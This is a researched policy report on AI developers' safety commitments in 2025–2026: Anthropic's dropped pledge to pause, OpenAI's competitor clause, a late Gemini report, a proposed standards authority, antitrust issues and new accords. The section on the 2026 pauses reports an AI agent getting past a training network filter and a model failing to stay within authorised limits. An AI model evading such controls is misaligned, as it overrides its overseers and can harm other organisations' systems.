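American AI developers do not always trust rivals with even their released models. In August 2026 OpenAI told Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. The companies settled the dispute in December with a new contract that has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Mutual testing would need similar protections, and probably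 stricter ones for unreleased models.

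## Promises weakened or withdrawn

Companies have removed promises, made them conditional on what competitors do, or carried them out late. Joint projects have shown no further public activity, without anyone announcing that they were over. OpenAI and Anthropic did not follow their cross-testing with a second round, but they had never promised one.

| Form of lapse | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
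| Promise removed | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards |
| Promise made conditional on competitors | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to change its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them |
| Promise performed late | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Google published its safety documentation about three weeks after releasing the model |
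| Inactive body | The Partnership on AI's work on foundation models | The newest publication dates from November 2024, and the promised yearly case examples never appeared |

The Partnership on AI is still active, although one of its projects is inactive. It continued after Access Now left in 2020, so that departure was not a lapse of this kind. Neither was Anthropic's deletion of the White House pledges from its website in 2025, because the company soon said it still followed them.

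Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own frameworks, but a company that weakens its framework may also weaken how it carries out joint promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, says that it helps the company meet its White House and Seoul commitments.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the rules for handling dangerous germs. Each level described what a model could do and what safeguards it needed. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both if they improved faster than its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it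 could afford a pause.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a document for the British government, Anthropic called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It also said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The 2023 text made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor did not qualify. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic excluded other companies' models when it measured how much risk its own model added.

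Anthropic loosened these rules in several steps before it dropped the pledge. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the second version, of October 2024, introduced a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into use, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

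| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Pause training of models as capable as one that still lacks the required ASL-3 security | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Competitors | Exception only in an extreme emergency | A footnote allows lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Competitors' progress and safeguards decide whether Anthropic promises to delay |
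| Stronger safeguards for later models | Define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that needs them | Many become recommendations for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Share test results where possible | Publish summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks and it has not yet matched those competitors.

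Suppose Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards are each about to finish a highly capable model. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors are not all safe, so neither of its promises to delay applies. Yet this is the situation where competition would put the most pressure on it to go ahead. It would still have to publish its risk assessment, and it could choose to wait.

The change removed no protection already in use. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The biggest loss concerns future models. For example, security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

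#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with the new policy. One problem was that its tests could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

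Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now thought uncertain results made a weak case for action, especially in what it called an anti-regulatory political climate. It also feared it could not meet the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

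The policy presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff an incentive not to recognise danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop work. Under the new policy, admitting a high risk has less serious consequences, which may make the Risk Reports more honest.

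#### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. In a second post, he writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, thinks specific commitments of this kind were a mistake. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them.

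Anthropic can answer that it always allowed itself to revise the policy and that it had disclosed an exception concerning competitors since 2024. This is a fair defence against the charge that it broke a binding rule, but a weaker one against the charge that it misled people, because it had advertised the pledge to a government and put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund also say the company failed to correct the widespread impression that the pledge was binding.

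They also make a criticism that does not depend on what Anthropic originally meant. A pause would have been a costly signal that Anthropic took a danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic identifies an unacceptable danger but justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. The reports require outside expert review only in limited circumstances, so Anthropic mostly judges its own work.

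Williams and Freund still ended up with a more favourable view than they started with. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. This is convincing if the promise would have failed anyway. But the old pledge could have influenced decisions without causing a pause, because staff who wanted more time for safeguards could point to the pause that would be required without them. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. The new policy relies on a public list of safety goals to create this pressure, and the main penalty for missing them is embarrassment.

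The change also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below its thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did so. But a company that uses this freedom to drop the condition for stopping removes the most demanding part of its promise.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

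OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, adding that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions to adjusting its requirements. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently meaning more protective than the rival's.

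The company presented the clause as a way to respond to changes among frontier developers. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. For example, if a rival's chatbot explains how to make a certain poison, ChatGPT's refusal to do so barely slows a poisoner but still inconveniences chemists with a legitimate reason to ask.

Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism and cites a response from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The concern is justified because an attacker may not know about the other model, or may find it less useful, so a second dangerous model can still add to the harm. The harm can also build up when several companies reason the same way. Suppose the first unprotected model creates a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each of four later ones adds 0.2 percentage points.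 Each later company can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the chance to 1.8%.

OpenAI's conditions make its clause stricter than Anthropic's footnote at the time. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government for regulation, but it set no minimum for its own safeguards. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. This limits each adjustment but not necessarily a series of them, because if the least careful developer weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could do the same and still be the more protective of the two.

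OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The condition that it publicly acknowledge an adjustment is the easiest for outsiders to use, because it gives them a chance to object. They would find it much harder to check the claim that total risk had not meaningfully increased.

According to Fortune, OpenAI's new framework also made optional the previously compulsory testing for the risk that a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Competitors' safeguards do not explain this change, because the clause about rivals covers a different decision.

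### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the world's most capable models, on 25 March 2025 without a system card explaining how it had tested the model. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller version at the end of April.

In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They based the accusation on the promises to be open about how a company assesses its models and what part outsiders play. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable.

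In April, Tulsee Doshi, who led Google's work on Gemini products, had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. Google planned to publish the card when it made the model generally available. After the letter, a spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its Seoul commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

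The Seoul text sets no explicit deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google did not miss one. A late report also does not show that the tests were late. But calling a model experimental is a weak reason to delay the report, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. If the label justified a delay, companies could also postpone reports for as long as they liked by keeping it.

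Google can therefore reasonably argue that it did not break the letter of the promise, but it did not give the public the information when it was most useful. California has since removed this ambiguity for the large developers its law covers by requiring them to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

### Did competition cause the lapses?

Competition is the usual explanation for weakened promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI both mention competitors in their new texts. To show that it caused a particular lapse, one would have to establish that:

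- keeping the promise would have cost the company time, money or customers
- rivals would not have accepted the same cost
- the company expected to lose something important as a result
- the company would have kept the promise if it had not faced this pressure

Anthropic's case supports the first premise only for future safeguards. The company says it put its ASL-3 protections in place at a reasonable cost, but it expected the next levels to cost far more, perhaps more than any single company could bear.

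The second premise is a prediction. In the February 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind. The third premise is plausible for a company that depends on income from its models, although Anthropic gives a different reason, that it would lose its influence on safety.

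Little direct evidence supports the fourth premise. Outsiders have the company's own explanation, which makes the decision look forced, but no internal record of what it would have done without competitors, so other explanations need to be considered.

#### Political change

Anthropic first widened its exception for competitors on 15 October 2024, three weeks before President Trump's election and while Biden's order on AI was still in force, so the new administration cannot have caused that step. It may have made the later ones easier. Anthropic itself partly blames the political climate, and OpenAI changed its framework three months after Trump took office.

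Politics explains little about why Google's report was late. The company had promised the British and South Korean governments, among others, that it would be open about its safety work, and political change in Washington did not prevent it from publishing the report on release day.

#### Technical difficulty

What Anthropic kept and what it dropped fit this explanation well. It kept the safeguards it had already built, and those it did not know how to build became recommendations. A company that cannot protect a model against a hostile state cannot keep a promise to do so, even if it wants to.

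However, Anthropic had also promised to pause if it could not build the safeguards. Technical difficulty explains why a pause had become more likely, but not why the company was no longer willing to accept one. The company's own reason for that is competition. Both explanations are therefore needed in this case. If the safeguards had been easy to build, Anthropic could have kept the pledge with little sacrifice, and if rivals had been bound by the same rule, the difficulty would have slowed them too.

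Uncertain test results also made the promise harder to apply. A rule to stop when a model is dangerous works badly if staff can study the model for nine months without learning whether it is dangerous. But a company can deal with this by treating doubtful cases as dangerous, as Anthropic did when it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards.

#### Promises that were unworkable from the start

Some promises may have failed because nobody could have kept them under realistic conditions. Companies sometimes promise too much when they commit to a standard before knowing what it will require or how much it will cost. In 2023 Anthropic compared its approach to "building the airplane while flying it", because it was making rules for systems that did not yet exist, and it left the higher safety levels mostly undefined.

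The argument about bad design explains the undefined higher levels better than it explains the pause. Anthropic made the pledge precisely because safeguards might fall behind, and it had said it would prepare its finances for a pause. It also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. If the pledge was unworkable because rivals would not stop, the argument about bad design is largely the argument about competition, except that it places the mistake earlier.

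Competition is a less convincing explanation for the other two cases. Google may have rushed its release to keep up with rivals and put off the report, but a short report takes little time to write if the tests are complete. Poor planning or a narrow view of what counted as a release could explain the delay just as well. The Partnership on AI's project had little effect on who sold the most models, so competition probably did not end it. Changed priorities are a more likely cause, though the Partnership has not explained why the publications stopped.

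Competition is therefore a good explanation for why companies weakened their promises to stop, a possible one for Google's delay, and a poor one for an inactive working group. Even in the first case, the evidence points at least as much to competition that companies expected as to sales they had already lost.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers can sometimes pause work despite competition, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks in August. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations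 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

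Shelving a release delays income and gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's pause came six months after the company had dropped its general pledge to pause, so a company can evidently pause even without a standing promise to do so.

The pauses are weaker evidence about how companies would behave in the situation that Anthropic described in February. The August pauses lasted weeks, whereas waiting for security that nobody knows how to build could take years. The pauses also followed real intrusions into other organisations' systems, which had brought bad publicity and a risk of legal action, so carrying on could have harmed the companies more than stopping. The two companies paused some of their work at around the same time, so each gave the other less of an advantage than it would have by stopping alone, though there is no public evidence that they agreed to do this.

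These decisions are hard to credit to any joint initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic made their joint promises about outside evaluators in September, after the first pauses. They could have discussed the incidents privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but neither has publicly said that a warning from the other led it to stop. The Seoul commitments called for this kind of restraint, but the known triggers were each company's own incidents and test results.

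OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, and that it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This closely matches what the framework requires. But the framework is older than the Seoul commitments, and by August 2026 California law also required OpenAI to follow it.

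## The planned standards body and competition law

Common rules would make pauses like those of August 2026 easier for companies, because none would fall behind by following them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write such rules. However, the body would have little power over a company that disobeyed it, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

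### From a public watchdog to a private one

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a body that would test the most powerful models before release. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* bases the proposed body on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the funding, but the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

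The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. Developers would share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. At first, developers would help write the tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them private so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

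Taking part would be voluntary until the tests proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with its direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. In a July statement, senior employees of several leading developers, including some of these companies, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI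 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

On 20 July Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were discussing an independent regulator with industry input. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the White House drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

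On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly and to coordinate on common safety standards. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. The essay probably did not start their talks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

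The biggest change since July is that the companies now plan to manage without government oversight, as Stan reports. According to 李, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

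Clearer commitments would be especially useful because signatories of earlier pledges, such as those made at Seoul, often decided for themselves what their promises required.

The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's testing center already does this, but some members of the group doubted that the center had enough resources. The group was considering candidates for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes. It had not yet approached all of them.

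One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but none of the three companies appears to have announced one by early December. The more detailed reports gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the target. It is therefore safest to treat the authority as a plan.

### What a private body would lack

FINRA is a private organisation, but American law bars most firms from trading securities for the public unless they belong to a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. It inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of its rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

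A private AI body would have no such authority unless Congress granted it. Members could sign a contract that allowed fines, but a company that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. Other developers might never join. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, bills still before Congress would require independent audits and testing before release.

Distance from the government could also be an advantage. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. The previous director of the Commerce Department's testing center lost the job after four days, which shows the danger of political control. But a body that three developers design and pay for would also need protection from those developers.

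Two older industry bodies show what can happen when companies regulate themselves without FINRA's legal powers.

| | FINRA | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Most brokers, by law | All operators of American commercial nuclear plants | Members of the main American chemical trade association | Undecided |
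| Who checks them | FINRA's examiners | Visiting teams that include staff from other plants | Mostly the companies themselves | Accredited auditors and perhaps the authority |
| Consequences of failure | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A poor rating, pressure from other executives and higher insurance costs | No effective penalties | Not announced |
| Role of government | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | A separate regulator licenses and inspects plants | Ordinary environmental law | No oversight planned |

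Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating, which the heads of the other companies also see. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

American nuclear plants became much safer in the decades after INPO began, but the federal regulator tightened its rules in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Its inspections also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

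INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because most electricity companies sold power in separate regions when it began. An inspector from one company therefore had little to gain from another's secrets. The companies also knew that a second major accident could turn the public against every nuclear plant. AI developers share some of that fear, because an attack by one company's agents brings demands to regulate all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to fear inspectors from a rival.

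The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging. Its American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to follow codes on subjects such as pollution prevention and worker safety. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996 and found that members improved more slowly.

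Part of the explanation may be that a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The study cannot rule out other differences between the two groups, but members would probably not have fallen behind if the programme had strongly improved their conduct. The association later required outside certification.

The Standards Authority would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA because it has no regulator behind it and no announced penalties. Accredited auditors would make it stricter than Responsible Care was in its early years, if a bad audit had consequences. Those consequences could come from outside the authority if large customers or insurers required its certificate, or if Illinois accepted its auditors for the yearly checks that begin in 2028.

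### When safety coordination breaks competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the reasons for them. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Customers who win a lawsuit can recover three times their losses.

Safety is not a general defence under American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Agreements about the pace of technology, not just prices, can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers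 settled without admitting the conspiracy.

The legal risk of cooperation among AI developers therefore depends on what they agree to do. Sharing warnings about jailbreaks carries little risk, and a 2014 policy statement by federal competition authorities supports sharing technical information about cyber threats. The risk is also fairly low if several companies write a common test for biological dangers and each decides alone how to respond to the results. It is much higher if they agree not to release any model above a certain capability before July, because customers would lose the competition that might have produced such a model sooner.

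Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction, noting that the 2014 statement may not cover agreements on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. On this view, the coordinated slowdown is legally the riskiest part of Hassabis's proposal. A body that published tests and let each company set its own release dates would carry much less legal risk.

#### The dispute over a waiver

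Amodei wrote in his essay that the government should help arrange talks between developers or at least allow them. It would not have to take part, he wrote, but it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to a version of Huamani's story in the Los Angeles Times. Lehane also thought the three companies could talk about safety without a waiver.

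They may both be right about different activities. Existing law probably allows most conversations about safety tests, as Lehane assumed, but companies can be much less sure that it allows them to agree on how fast to develop their models. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an exemption much broader than a waiver for conversations, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that some senators had also tried to add an exemption to a defence bill.

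Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under Biden, agreed that legitimate safety cooperation needed no exemption.

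A company that wants more certainty can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to sue. A favourable answer reduces the risk of a government lawsuit but does not stop customers from suing. Developers need a statute to protect them from customers' lawsuits. One possible source of protection is the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require developers to report their tests. It lets companies defend themselves against competition claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The government would have to supervise the agreement, so the arrangement would be more public than Amodei's waiver for private talks.

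Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the White House Accord, which has a clause on regular meetings, gives companies such an exemption.

#### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies formed an illegal pact on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call. They argue that a slower pace would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they also cite the employees' statement from July as evidence that coordination began earlier.

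The subscribers object to an agreement among the companies to slow down, not to each company slowing down on its own. The agreement may also be the hardest part to prove. Executives can support the same idea in public without promising one another to act on it, and courts usually want more evidence than similar behaviour. The August pauses are weak evidence because they came before the essay and followed incidents at the companies themselves. A written rule on release dates from the new authority would be far stronger evidence. There is no public sign yet of a ruling on these arguments.

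### Do joint standards protect incumbents?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing them. Cohere wrote joint guidance with OpenAI and AI21 Labs in 2022, though it did not require competitors to pass any tests.

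Standards can hurt smaller rivals even if every company follows the same rules. Suppose testing a model costs $10 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $100 million. The companies that write a standard can also choose tests that suit their own products. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who narrowly voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court later ruled that the steel interests were not immune from a competition lawsuit.

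Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the objection because it exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably also exclude Meta and many developers of open models. A small company would have no testing costs until it built one of the most capable models, and by then it would usually have plenty of money.

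That may not remain true. Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A small company could then reach the threshold before it had much revenue, just as it became a serious competitor. California's revenue threshold avoids this problem, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. Larger members could instead pay for smaller members' tests.

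Defenders of a slowdown can also argue that companies protecting their lead do not usually offer to slow their own development, because rivals could then catch up. This is a good reply if only the leaders slow down. If every frontier company has to follow the same pace, the leaders keep their positions and may save money on the race. The charge of protecting incumbents is therefore stronger against a joint slowdown than against published tests that any developer can use. Its strength also depends on who sets the threshold. Under the reported plan, the authority itself would set it, and its founders had not yet decided who else could join.

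## The pledges of autumn 2026

While the Standards Authority was still a plan, developers made or supported three other sets of public promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and ten joined the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Several companies helped write the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that took part in all three. In September, both also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

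### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The accord is two pages long and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine:

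1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
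4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Suppose a developer's first layer includes a network filter meant to keep its agents off the internet during training. The internal team might try 100 times to get past the filter and succeed five times. An auditor would test whether that result was right and whether staff had closed the gaps, and the board committee would see both reports. The reported terms set no limit on how many attempts may succeed, so each company can apparently set its own.

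The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Four of them already meet through the Frontier Model Forum, so the main change is that xAI and Nvidia will take part.

On 3 December, government officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By then it will also "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

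In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reports that Semafor described these deadlines as binding, and adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting is not binding in any ordinary sense. Still, the dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, journalists can ask all six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

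### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states among the first supporters: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies on the list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also joined, including SaferAI, whose researchers had scored the Seoul safety frameworks.

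The declaration stayed open to new supporters. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI without explanation. The company may have withdrawn, or the Dutch list may be incomplete.

**Evaluation.** The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could argue that this wording doesn't require it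 to give evaluators more access than it already does.

**Incident warning.** The signatories say they are committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems, but the details are weaker. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, including between rival companies. They also see value in exploring whether a new mechanism would help. None of this requires a company to send a warning within a set number of hours or days.

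**Shutdown.** Developers commit to having a reliable way to stop any model they run themselves, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. This is one of the firmer promises in the text, but it does not cover copies of an open model that other people run, and it sets no rules for when a developer must stop a model.

The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits under the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not seem to object to outside checks in general. They may have disliked something in the Paris text, such as its promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but there is no public evidence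 of this.

### The Dumfries House Principles

After King Charles's meeting with AI leaders in September, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran confidential talks on the text. Its ten principles, in shortened form, are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Caution at the frontier of AI development is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power carries responsibility, and nobody should gain unchecked power through AI.
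5. People must remain accountable for the gravest decisions, such as killing or convicting someone.
6. The principles apply to physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars, as well as software.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. The benefits and burdens of AI, including its use of energy, water and land, should fall fairly.
9. AI should expand fulfilling work and protect the entry-level jobs in which young people start.
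10. AI should widen access to education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

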